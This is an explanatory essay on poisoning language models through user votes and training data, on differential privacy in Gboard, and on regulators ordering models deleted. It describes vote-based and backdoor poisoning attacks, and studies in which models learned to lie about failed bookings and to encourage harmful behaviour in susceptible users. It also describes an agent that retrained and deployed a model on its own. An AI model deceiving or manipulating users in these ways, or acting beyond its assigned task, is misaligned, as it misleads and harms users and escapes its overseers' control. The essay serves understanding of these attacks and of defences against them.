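The large batches that Cursor used to train Composer may not stop someone from deliberately teaching the model something. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested what one attacker could do using only messages and thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes. A few hundred votes led a small model to prefer false claims in a multiple-choice test. New tests in a revised version, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, make the attack look weaker for planting facts but more worrying for planting bad coding habits.

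### From a vote to a change in the weights

A provider that trains on votes, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, saves each vote with the user's message and the model's answer. Because the user doesn't write the answer, a vote may seem only to encourage or discourage something the model already does.

The attacker gets around this by writing a message that leads the model to give either a true answer or the planted one, then voting for the planted one and against the true one. Hillel and colleagues tried such a message on GPT-5, which gave the planted answer 43% of the time. They couldn't train GPT-5 on the resulting votes, so the test shows only that a much stronger model would also produce planted answers for an attacker to vote for.

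For the training itself they mostly used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that learns from single up or down votes. Training reduces a quantity called the loss:

L(θ) = E[1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))], where r = log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

- x is the user's message, y is the model's answer, and f is the vote, +1 or −1.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model, with its current weights θ, gives answer y to message x. π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the reference model, a copy from before this training.
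- r is therefore zero at the start, and positive once training has made the answer more likely.
- z is the average of r over all the answers the model might now give to x. Subtracting it means an answer has to gain more than the model's answers have drifted in general.
- β controls how quickly the effect of a vote levels off. Hillel and colleagues set it to 0.1.
- σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5, and E is the average over all the votes.

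At the start, each vote contributes 0.5 to the average. Suppose training triples the probability of one upvoted answer while z stays near zero. Then r is log 3, or about 1.1, and that vote's loss falls to 1 − σ(0.11), or about 0.47. If the vote had been negative, the loss would have risen to about 0.53. Training therefore makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely. The formula has no term for whether the answer is true, who voted, or how often that person has voted before.

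### Why the lesson leaves the conversation

The attacker's odd message is not what other users will type, so the preference has to carry over to ordinary questions. It can do so because the same weights produce both answers. Let g₁ be the direction in which the weights must move to make the planted answer more likely after the attacker's message, and g₂ the direction that would make it more likely after an ordinary question. For a small training step on the attacker's upvote,

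change in log π_θ(planted answer | ordinary question) ≈ c × (g₁ · g₂)

where c is a positive number that depends on the step size. The dot product g₁ · g₂ is large when both directions move the same weights the same way, and close to zero when they have little to do with each other. If both messages mention the same invented animal, there is probably a good deal of overlap. Hillel and colleagues got a stronger effect when they added the ordinary question to the end of the attacker's message, which fits this explanation.

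### Picking a false answer and writing one

Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion weights. The standard training set had 2,000 examples, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public dataset that stood in for ordinary users' feedback.

One planted claim was that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle. Before training, the model picked this claim about 5% of the time when given two options. (The 2025 version of the paper gives this baseline as 0.05% in one place and 5% in another.) After training on the attacker's votes, it picked the claim 51% of the time, or 65% when the attacker's messages included the ordinary question. The figure rose to 97% when the researchers wrote poisoned examples directly into the training data, which a user could not do.

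The 2026 version adds tests in which the model had to answer in its own words, with GPT-4o judging the answers.

| What the attacker planted, with 200 of 2,000 examples poisoned | Multiple choice | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, through votes | 65% | Almost no effect |
| False financial news, through votes | 81% | Almost no effect |
| Insecure code, through votes | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animal, written directly into the data | 97% | 93% |

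For the animal and the financial news, the model went back to its original answers even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 of 10,000 examples poisoned, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. The workshop poster for *LLM Hypnosis* gives 11% for the animal and 8% for the news "at large training data volume".

A model can become more likely to pick a false answer than a true one on a multiple-choice question and still rarely write the false one in conversation. As an invented example, suppose that a model asked about wags has a 0.4% chance of writing a particular true sentence and a 0.02% chance of writing a particular false one. If it has to choose between those two, it picks the false one about 5% of the time. If training then raises the false sentence's chance to 0.7%, the model picks it about 64% of the time, but a user who asks what a wag is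 will see it in fewer than one answer in a hundred.

Two details in the appendix further weaken the multiple-choice results. The planted statements in the test appear to come from the same file as those in the training data, so the model may partly have recognised familiar sentences. For the tests where the model answered in its own words, the researchers lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to keep the model from collapsing. The multiple-choice results came from models trained at the higher rate, so those models may not have been able to hold a normal conversation.

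The result for code is more troubling. The attacker's votes favoured programs that don't check a server's identity, which lets an eavesdropper intercept the data. The model could already write such programs, so the votes only had to make it do so more often. Hillel and colleagues think this is why the code attack worked so much better than planting a new fact. GPT-4o could also already flatter users, and Composer could already ask needless questions, so bad habits may be the bigger risk from feedback in general.

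On a short general-knowledge test, the model scored 63.2% before training and 62.9% after the researchers wrote the animal directly into its training data. Its scores also stayed roughly level after the vote-based attacks. A provider that checked only general ability before a release would have no reason to hold back any of these models.

The 2026 version also repeats the animal attack with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. The model gave the planted claim in 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of answers in its own words. KTO reached 65%, so it is hard to accept Hillel and colleagues' description of the two methods' results as comparable. The gap suggests that the choice of training method matters a lot.

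*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap when 10% of the pairs in DPO training were poisoned to teach models to express a negative view of AI. The models learned to rate the poisoned answers above the alternatives, but Pythia models wrote the intended kind of answer only 30% of the time, and Qwen models only 7%. The attacker could write the training data directly, so the limits of voting can't explain the weak result.

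### How far this applies to a real product

The experiments used vote records built by a script, not votes cast on a live product. The researchers trained on these records without filtering suspicious messages, limiting votes per account or removing duplicates. They acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate, and contacted major providers about the attack.

Real training also mixes votes with other signals, as it did for GPT-4o. A false claim about the stock market should score badly on any signal for correctness, but insecure code that runs properly might score well. The model's size matters too, though the direction of the effect is less clear. A larger model has probably learned more about the stock market, which should make it harder to mislead, but it may also learn more from each example.

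The biggest doubt is whether one attacker could supply enough of the feedback. In the standard experiment, one person supplied a tenth of it. If a product trains on a million votes at a time, a tenth is 100,000 votes, which would take one person 833 hours to cast at 30 seconds each. But if the attack depends on the number of poisoned votes rather than their share, 200 might be enough, and one person could cast those in an hour and forty minutes.

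### Why more ordinary data doesn't dilute the poison

Hillel and colleagues tested this with the false financial news. With no poisoned examples, the model chose the false headlines about a third of the time (32% in the 2025 version of the paper, 34% in the 2026 version). With 250 to 1,000 poisoned examples, it chose them 75–87% of the time. When 1,000 poisoned examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, it still chose them 73% of the time. The 2026 version describes this mix as a ratio of 1 to 100, which would mean only 100 poisoned examples. The 2025 version gives a ratio of 1 to 10, which is safer to rely on because it supports the weaker claim.

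That experiment shows that poisoning a tenth of the data is enough, but one user among millions would contribute a much smaller share. The evidence for much smaller shares comes from a different kind of poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) worked with Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute on *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, the trigger was a phrase that made the model write gibberish.

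Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The largest was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The attack failed at every size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. When the researchers trained an existing 8-billion-weight model to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger, raising the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to the attack.

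Hillel and colleagues' suggested explanation is that the poisoned examples all push the model's weights in the same direction, while most ordinary examples push in unrelated directions. If each of 200 poisoned votes pushes the model 1 unit towards the planted answer, and ordinary votes have no effect on that answer, the total push is 200 units whether there are 1,800 ordinary votes or 10,000. Each training step averages over a small batch, so extra ordinary votes dilute the poisoned ones in each step, but they also add steps, which keeps the total about the same.

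Suppose each ordinary vote pushes back by 0.02 units. With 1,800 of them the total is 164, and with 10,000 it is zero. Dilution can work if enough of the ordinary data contradicts the planted lesson. It might protect a model's answer about the capital of France, which many people ask about, but it does little for a subject that nobody else mentions. A small company or a private individual would probably be an easier target than a famous one.

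Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, used an exactly solvable mathematical model to calculate how strong a trigger, α, has to be if an attacker controls a fraction π of the training data. When the model can only combine fixed features of the input, α grows in proportion to π^(−1/2), so an attacker whose share of the data is a hundred times smaller needs a trigger ten times as strong. When the model can learn its own features, as modern networks do, α grows only as π^(−1/4), and the same attacker needs a trigger about 3.2 times as strong. Dilution still makes the attack harder in this model, but much less than older theories implied. The loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs is proportional to π², so it is almost undetectable when π is small.

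The number 250 is not a general threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs meant to plant a hidden tool call in a 4-billion-weight model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those made up almost half of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data here too, although the amount of ordinary data varied only fourfold. More ordinary data helped the attacker in one respect, by teaching the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent.

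Anthropic says its result with Souly and colleagues concerns a low-stakes behaviour and may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also argues that attackers find it harder to get any particular document into the training data than to produce enough documents. That difficulty offers less protection against malicious votes, because a product with feedback buttons invites every user to submit training data. The attacker's main obstacle is then whatever selection the provider makes afterwards.

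Training on a random sample of votes could restore some of the protection that people expect from dilution. If a provider receives 10 million votes and trains on a random 100,000, an attacker who cast 1,000 votes will on average get 10 of them into the training set. Other users' votes already make the attacker's share small, and sampling also reduces the number of poisoned examples.

### Harmful lessons from honest votes

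A small group of users can also teach a model something harmful without meaning to. Before LLM Hypnosis appeared, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on votes from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used KTO in repeated rounds, each time having the latest version of the model talk to these users and then training it on their votes.

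In one set of conversations, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by things like drugs or violence. Most rated sensible advice highly, but some preferred encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else sensible advice, even when only 2% of users preferred encouragement. It identified them from descriptions of their character and past behaviour. The ratings from the other 98% didn't prevent this, because the model learned from them how to treat a different kind of user.

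A change to shared weights can therefore reach every user but harm only a few, which makes the harm hard to find. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. An auditor would have to test the model with conversations like those of the susceptible users, and might not know who those users are.

In another setting, a booking assistant's attempts to book a trip failed, but the user couldn't see this. Users gave bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of their trips, which the filter was less likely to catch. Mixing in safety training data also did little, even when it made up 75%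 of the total, though it made the models look better on the standard tests.

The study's main weakness is that other language models played the users. Williams and colleagues reply that only a small minority of real users would have to vote this way, which seems fair. Their reply leaves open how large that minority is and how strongly a real provider's other reward signals would counteract its votes.

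Five months later, GPT-4o's sycophantic update supported the concern about real users' votes, but not the specific claim about targeting, because the model flattered users in general. LLM Hypnosis then examined deliberate misuse, which Williams and colleagues had listed as one possible source of bad feedback. They had also suggested that a product's memory could make targeting more precise, since a model could learn to behave harmfully only when the user's stored profile appears in its input. Neither study tested deliberate misuse together with this kind of targeting.

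### Stopping the votes before training

Hillel and colleagues did not test any defences. A defence would most naturally come before training, while the votes are still readable records. A provider could look for accounts that vote unusually often, messages that dictate the possible answers, and many votes on one obscure subject. Removing near-duplicates might have weakened the experimental attack considerably, because many of the 200 poisoned examples were probably very similar. A sample configuration in the paper lists ten invented facts about the animal, and the script repeats entries to fill the training set.

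An attacker could respond by varying the wording. When Hillel and colleagues mixed several styles of message, the attack worked about 2.5% better in the own-words tests. A cap on votes per account would force the attacker to use more accounts. With a cap of 20, for instance, 1,000 votes would need 50 accounts, which is inconvenient but possible.

If the provider discovers the planted claim only after training, it can still search the saved votes for the claim, find the accounts responsible and leave their votes out of the next round of training. If every new version starts from the same clean model, the next one will not have learned the claim. If the provider keeps training the current version, as Cursor did with Composer, the model may keep repeating the claim for some time. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened one of their backdoors slowly and at varying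 speeds.

Backdoors can also survive later training of a different kind. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) followed backdoors from a model's initial training through three later stages, including DPO and reinforcement learning. The attack worked more often in larger models, which the researchers think are better at retaining a rare association. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the harmful output in at most 0.06% of samples, so a provider could easily conclude that the later training had removed the backdoor.

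## Gboard: limiting what one person can put into shared weights

Google limits how far any one phone can move the shared weights of Gboard, its phone keyboard app, whatever the owner types. Unlike filtering out malicious votes before training, this doesn't require Google to recognise malicious input. The limit is mainly meant to stop the keyboard from learning one person's secrets and suggesting them to strangers. It also makes it harder for someone to teach the keyboard something false, but it offers much less protection if that person controls several phones.

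### Planting a secret to see whether it leaks

*The Secret Sharer* (2018) set out a way to test whether a model memorises private text. Researchers choose a format, such as "my door code is" followed by four digits, fill in random digits, add the sentence to the training data and train the model as usual. Random digits can't help the model with its real task, so any trace of them in the model is unintended memorisation. The paper reports using the method on Smart Compose, a Google model that suggests how to finish a sentence.

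The obvious check is to give the trained model the start of the sentence and see whether it produces the code. But a model can come to favour the right code slightly without ever writing it. To detect this, the researchers compare the probability that the model gives the planted code with the probabilities it gives all the other possible codes. If there are N possible codes and the planted one has rank r, then

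exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r

For a four-digit code, N is 10,000. If the planted code ranks first, it has the maximum exposure of log₂ 10,000 − log₂ 1, or about 13.3 bits. At rank 100 the exposure is 6.6 bits, and at rank 5,000 it is 1 bit. A model that never saw the code would place it at a random rank, for an average exposure of about 1.4 bits, so a low score is not evidence of memorisation.

The maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates, as *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) points out, so scores from different formats aren't directly comparable. With a six-digit code, an exposure of 13.3 bits would mean that the planted code ranked only 100th out of a million.

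Secrets can get into a model's weights even when nobody decided to train on them. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* describes a 2026 experiment by Irregular, a lab that tests AI agents. The application used a language model to translate ordinary requests into a fictional query language called kelp. Irregular told a coding agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make sure the application handled their queries. The agent trained the model further and deployed the new version, without changing the application's code. Irregular had planted six made-up values in the training data, and the new model could reproduce three of them: an API key (a password that one program uses to access another), an email address and a home address.

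If the key had been real, someone with access only to the new model might have been able to extract it. TechRadar gives no exposure figures for the other three values, so the model may have partly memorised them too.

### How phones train a shared keyboard

Gboard uses small language models to suggest the next word and to choose between possible corrections. The ones Google described in 2023 had 2.4 to 6.4 million weights, about a thousandth as many as the model in the voting experiments. Google trains them on what people type because this improves them a great deal, even when web text is also available.

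Google trained these models by federated learning, in which many devices train one model together without handing over their raw data. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) explained that what people typed stayed on their phones. However, each phone still had to report how its training had changed the model. *Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) showed that an attacker could use these reports to recover typed words with high accuracy and to reconstruct whole sentences.

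The phones therefore needed a limit on what their reports could reveal. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe how Google added one. A round of training works like this:

1. The server sends the current model to about 6,500 phones that are charging and on an unmetered connection.
2. Each phone trains its copy on its owner's typing. Its update, Δ, is the new weights minus the old ones.
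3. If the update is larger than a fixed cap, C, the phone shrinks it to that size. This is called clipping.
4. The server adds the updates together, adds random noise, divides by the number of phones and uses the result to change the shared weights.

Training takes hundreds or thousands of rounds. After a phone takes part in one, it has to wait two to six days, depending on the model, before it can take part again.

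The formula for clipping is

clipped Δ = Δ × min(1, C / ‖Δ‖)

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the update, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose a model has only two weights, a phone's update is (6, 8) and the cap is 5. The update's length is 10, so the phone halves it to (3, 4). An update of length 2 would stay as it was. Someone who types the same false sentence a thousand times may produce a larger update than somebody who types it once, but clipping holds both to the same maximum.

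The noise then hides what remains. For most of the 2023 models, its standard deviation in any one direction was 7C, seven times the largest update a single phone could contribute in a round. If all 6,500 phones push in the same direction, their updates can add up to 6,500C, more than 900 times that standard deviation, but three phones can contribute at most 3C, which the noise will usually hide.

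This is a simplification, because the noise in different rounds is related. If the noise were independent each round, the total error in the weights would keep growing. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) explains how the server can instead choose each round's noise to partly cancel noise from earlier rounds, which makes the final model more accurate for the same level of privacy.

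For two of the 2023 models, Google also used secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that gives the server the sum of the updates without revealing individual ones.

### A limit on one person's effect

Clipping and noise together make it possible to prove differential privacy. Let D be the data on all the participating phones, and D′ the same data with one phone's contribution set to zero. M is the training process, including its random noise, and S is any set of models that the process might produce, such as all those that rank a particular door code first. Training satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

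Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr means probability, and the inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. δ is a small allowance for cases that break the main limit, and Google reports its results with δ set to 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

If ε is 1 and δ is small enough to ignore, one person's participation can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e, or about 2.72. Suppose a woman types a randomly chosen four-digit door code. A model trained without her phone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ranking that code first. If her phone takes part, the chance is at most 2.72 in 10,000.

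A planted-string test can't establish this, because it covers only the strings the testers planted. In 2020, Google used such tests to check a version of Gboard's training that used clipping and noise but had no formal guarantee.

*Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) lists guarantees for the models that Google had released. The last two columns of the table below show the formula's results for those guarantees.

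| Gboard model | ε | Largest factor, e^ε | Maximum chance that the door code ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese in Brazil, 2024 | 0.994 | 2.7 | 0.027% |
| Spanish in Spain, 2024 | 3.42 | 31 | 0.31% |
| Spanish in Spain, 2023 | 5.37 | 215 | 2.1% |
| Spanish in Spain, 2022 | 8.9 | 7,300 | 73% |
| Portuguese in Portugal, 2023 | 13.69 | 880,000 | No limit |

Xu and Zhang describe an ε of 10 as reasonable and an ε of 1 as strong, which is a common view in machine learning. But an ε of 10 allows one person's data to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 22,000, so it can't by itself guarantee that a four-digit code stays secret. They say that attempts to extract data from such models suggest the models may be more private than the worst case implies. This is plausible, since the guarantee has to hold even against somebody who knows everyone else's data. For the models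 with weaker guarantees, though, the reassurance comes mostly from these tests rather than from the guarantee.

The difference between Brazil and Portugal comes largely from population. Google estimated that it could draw on 16.6 million phones for Brazilian Portuguese but only 830,000 in Portugal. With 6,500 phones in each round, training in Portugal soon had to reuse phones, and one phone could take part up to eight times in 530 rounds. To get ε below 1 in Brazil, Google used more than 12,000 phones per round and let each take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. People who write in a widely used language can therefore get better privacy from the same method.

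The guarantee also covers only one training run. If a person contributes to two runs, each with an ε of 1, the combined limit is an ε of 2, and after a year of monthly runs it is 12. Continual learning from the same people therefore weakens their protection, unless the developer adds more noise or uses each person's data less often.

### The cost in accuracy

The published effects on performance are small. Xu and colleagues compared four of the private models with the neural networks they replaced, which had no privacy guarantee. The accuracy of next-word suggestions rose by 0.11% to 0.40%, and the rate at which people picked a suggestion changed by between −0.39% and +0.19%. But the new models were also first trained on public web text, which may have made up for some of the accuracy lost to noise.

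A test on public data from the programming site Stack Overflow gives a cleaner comparison, since only the level of privacy changed. One of the models that McMahan and colleagues trained predicted the next word correctly 24.8% of the time with an ε of 8 and 23.1% with an ε of 2, a drop that is noticeable for a keyboard but leaves it usable.

By February 2024 Google had released more than 30 Gboard models with these guarantees, in at least 15 countries, and it required differential privacy for any new Gboard language model trained on user data.

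### From phones to sealed servers

Google has since replaced part of this system. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version already in production, in which phones encrypt their training data and upload it. Training then runs in trusted execution environments, which are servers built so that even their operator can't look inside while a program runs. The data now leave the phone, but only programs named in a public log can decrypt them.

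Before uploading anything, the phone checks that the log lists these programs. Outside experts can read those programs and confirm that they add enough noise. People now have to trust the hardware, rather than trusting Google to add the noise correctly as they did with the old system. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted execution environments have known security limitations.

The new system can also achieve the same privacy with less noise, because it collects the uploads before training begins and can space out each phone's turns. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, this reduced the maximum number of turns per phone from eight to three.

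In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, the best new model matched the existing one on typing speed and on how often people changed words. Its privacy budget was a third as large, at 0.215 instead of 0.641 on a scale called zCDP, where lower values mean stronger privacy. Google's published conversions for other models suggest that these budgets correspond to ε values of about 4.1 and 7.5.

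The new system also spreads influence more evenly. Under the old system, 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed to a Japanese model, and phones that were available more often were more likely to be selected. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all equally.

### Ten phones instead of one

Differential privacy limits the effect of one contributor, but the limit weakens quickly when several work together. Suppose an attacker has ten accounts, each on its own phone, and ε is 1. Removing one phone's data can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most e, so removing all ten phones' data can change it by a factor of at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000. That bound is too loose to give any practical protection.

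Far fewer than ten phones may be enough to make the guarantee meaningless. Suppose that, without any interference, Gboard has a 1% chance of learning to suggest a certain insult after a politician's name. One phone could raise that chance to at most 2.7%, and three could raise it to at most 20%. With five, the formula gives a maximum of 148%, so it no longer sets any limit.

The formula limits what an attacker could achieve but doesn't predict it. Ten phones among several million would probably have very little effect, since the noise would still be larger than their combined push in most rounds. But that expectation depends on the numbers Google chose, and Xu and colleagues report no test with coordinated phones. The same arithmetic applies to honest users. Someone who types on a phone and a tablet counts as two contributors, so with an ε of 1 the bound on that person's influence is e²,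 or about 7.4.

Clipping is probably the more useful half of the method against manipulation. With each phone's contribution capped, an attacker trying to make up a tenth of every round, the same share as in the voting attack, would need about a tenth of all the phones, roughly 83,000 in Portugal and 1.7 million in Brazil. A smaller share might still do some harm.

The old system clipped updates on the phone, so a phone running altered software could presumably have sent an update that was too large. Xu and colleagues note that a phone that breaks the rules doesn't weaken the privacy of those that follow them, but this doesn't address its effect on the shared weights. Secure aggregation would have made such a phone hard to find, since the server couldn't see individual updates. The new system trains on the server, which should prevent oversized updates, though an attacker can still type whatever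 they like.

### Confined, but hard to read or remove

None of this makes the learned changes easier to inspect. If Gboard began to suggest the insult, an engineer couldn't look up the sentences it learned from, because Google designed the system so that its staff can't read them. In the new version, the operator can see which uploads the server uses in each round, but not their contents. Snowflake's reviewer could trace a mistaken rule to one complaint, but Google deliberately gave up that kind of tracing to protect users' privacy.

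A small ε makes removing one person's data almost unnecessary, because it means the model is nearly indistinguishable from one trained without that data. This argument works for the Brazilian model but fails for an ε of 10. Removing a lesson that many people taught is harder still, and the argument doesn't help with a habit the model picked up from 50,000 phones.

To remove such a habit, Google could go back to an older model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Retraining without the data that caused it would be harder, because the keys to the uploads expire (after 30 days in one example from Daly and colleagues), and then no program can decrypt the data.

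The new system also limits which parts of a training run can be repeated. In another of the paper's examples, a program releases a model every ten rounds and fails during round 206. It can resume from the state it saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but no earlier. If it repeated earlier rounds with new noise, it would release a second noisy version of results that were already out, and anybody who compared the two could learn more about the data than the privacy guarantee allows. This limit conflicts with reversibility, because selective removal would require repeating the training with one thing changed.

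Clipping and noise also suppress useful information that only a few people could contribute. They suppress the name of a small village, a new slang word or a correction that only three specialists know just as they suppress a secret or a lie from three phones, because the formula doesn't account for whether the text is true or useful.

Google tries to make up for some of this outside the main training. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes working with language experts on Gboard's dictionaries and using a separate process to find words on people's phones that the dictionaries lack. That process also uses differential privacy, so a word known only to a handful of people will presumably stay missing.

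### Larger models and smaller units

Gboard's models are tiny by current standards. The new system had trained models of up to 10 million weights by September 2026, and Cursor's Composer 2 has about 100,000 times as many. Daly and colleagues think much larger models may need graphics processors inside the sealed servers, as well as faster communication between them.

Google has applied differential privacy to a larger model, but with a different unit of protection. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with 1 billion weights, trained with the method throughout its initial training. Google described it at release as the largest such model whose weights anyone could download. Its guarantee, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, looks stronger than most of Gboard's.

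However, the guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, whereas Gboard's covers everything on one device. An ε of 2 allows a factor of 7.4 for one sequence. If somebody's blog fills five sequences, the bound for the whole blog is e¹⁰, or 22,000, the same as for the ten colluding phones. Repeated text also weakens the guarantee. The training process could sample a document up to seven times, and each copy counted separately, so even a document that fitted into one sequence could have a bound of e¹⁴, or 1.2 million.

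In practice the model seems to have memorised very little. The team took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no matches, even allowing for small differences, whereas every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had memorised a detectable amount. The test provides good evidence against word-for-word copying, but it wouldn't detect a fact about someone that the model could state in different words.

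The loss in performance was much larger than for a keyboard. On a test of easy science questions, VaultGemma scored 51.8%, against 71.3% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. On a trivia test it scored 11.2%, against 39.8%. One would expect a larger loss on trivia if noise hides facts that appear in only a few places, though Gemma 3 also had a newer design and training method, which probably explains part of the gap. *VaultGemma* compares the model's overall performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

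VaultGemma learned from a fixed collection of text, so it is an example of private training but not of learning after deployment. A company that wanted to train an existing chatbot on its users' conversations could apply clipping and noise to that training alone. To protect each user rather than each passage of text, it would have to group conversations by user and cap each group's combined effect, as Google does with each phone. The guarantee still wouldn't cover anything the model had memorised during its original training.

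Google uses a less direct method for Gboard's proofreading feature, which runs on a large language model. Google Research's *Synthetic and federated* describes privacy-preserving synthetic data, artificial text that the company generates for training. Engineers can read this text before using it, unlike what people type into Gboard, so the method may restore some of their ability to inspect what a model is about to learn.

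## Removing one person's data from trained weights

Most models have no privacy guarantee like Gboard's, so a person who wants their data out of the weights has to ask for removal afterwards. Regulators can order removal, and several have made companies destroy whole models. Removing one person's data from a model that stays in use is much harder. Only retraining without the data is sure to work, and the methods tried on language models that need less computation often leave the information in the weights.

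### What the law asks for

In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalised a settlement with Everalbum, whose Ever app stored people's photos. It alleged that the company had switched on face recognition for most users without asking them, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts after promising to delete them. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* set these deadlines:

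- Within 30 days, Everalbum had to delete the photos and videos of everyone who had asked to close an account.
- Within 90 days, it had to delete the face embeddings (lists of numbers computed from a face) of every user who had not expressly agreed to them.
- Also within 90 days, it had to delete every model or algorithm it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users.

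The company had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep material if another law or a court required it, but had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why.

The order required Everalbum to delete whole models rather than remove individual faces from them. Because of the words "in part", this applied even to a model to which the app's users had contributed only a little. That is harsh, but a company can truthfully swear that it has deleted a file, and nobody at Everalbum could have sworn that a particular face had left no trace in the weights. The order let the company train new models on the photos of users who gave consent. It also had a precedent. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* notes that the FTC's 2019 order against the political data firm Cambridge Analytica already covered algorithms.

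European law leaves more room for other remedies. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, advised them on AI models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The board considers that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract that person's data from the model or that a query could produce it, even by accident. Regulators have to consider every means of obtaining the data that someone is reasonably likely to use, including direct access to the model.

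If a model passes this test, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, even if the developer trained it unlawfully. If it fails, people may be able to demand erasure, and a regulator that finds an infringement can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If erasing only that part isn't possible, the regulator can order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself. The remedy must be proportionate, and the regulator may take into account that the developer could retrain the model instead.

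The EDPB mentions unlearning only as an extra safeguard that a developer might offer. Its wording covers techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data", although removal and suppression are very different outcomes.

France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, advises developers that still have the training data to consider retraining the model unless this would be disproportionate, which depends mostly on how sensitive the data are and what harm their disclosure could do (*Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, 2024). Developers can retrain periodically to handle several requests at once. They normally have a month to respond, and can take two more if the requests are complex or numerous. When retraining would be disproportionate, the finalised recommendations require filters on the model's output, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations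 for AI system development under GDPR*. For these filters, the CNIL prefers general rules against producing personal data over a list of the people who complained.

### Deletions in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the South Korean regulator that had investigated Lee Luda ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that estimated whether customers would have enough money to cover purchases in Apple's App Store. According to PIPC (2025), another payment company, Kakao Pay, supplied the data without proper consent. It sent records on its users three times in 2018 so that Alipay could build the model, then sent more every day from June 2019 to May 2024. Alipay updated the model as the data arrived. About 40 million people were affected, including Android users, who did not need an Apple score.

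Rolling back to an earlier version would not have helped, because even the first version was built from data that Kakao Pay had no right to send. In June 2026 a Seoul court upheld the sanctions against Kakao Pay (Sung, 2026, *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*), but that case didn't concern the order to destroy the model.

Clarifai, an American company that sells face recognition, deleted models in April 2026. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that it also deleted 3 million photos that the dating site OkCupid had given it in 2014. The FTC had just settled with OkCupid over the transfer but had not accused Clarifai of anything. Clarifai didn't answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use. If some of them were in use for most of those twelve years, nearly everything they did happened before they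 were deleted.

The owners of these specialised models could apparently do without them. The dispute over ChatGPT is harder to resolve because hundreds of millions of people use it. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI told four Canadian regulators investigating GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that "untraining" a language model to remove particular personal information is not currently feasible. The company said that when someone asks for deletion, it adds their details to a blocklist, which stops ChatGPT from producing them, and filters them out of future training runs.

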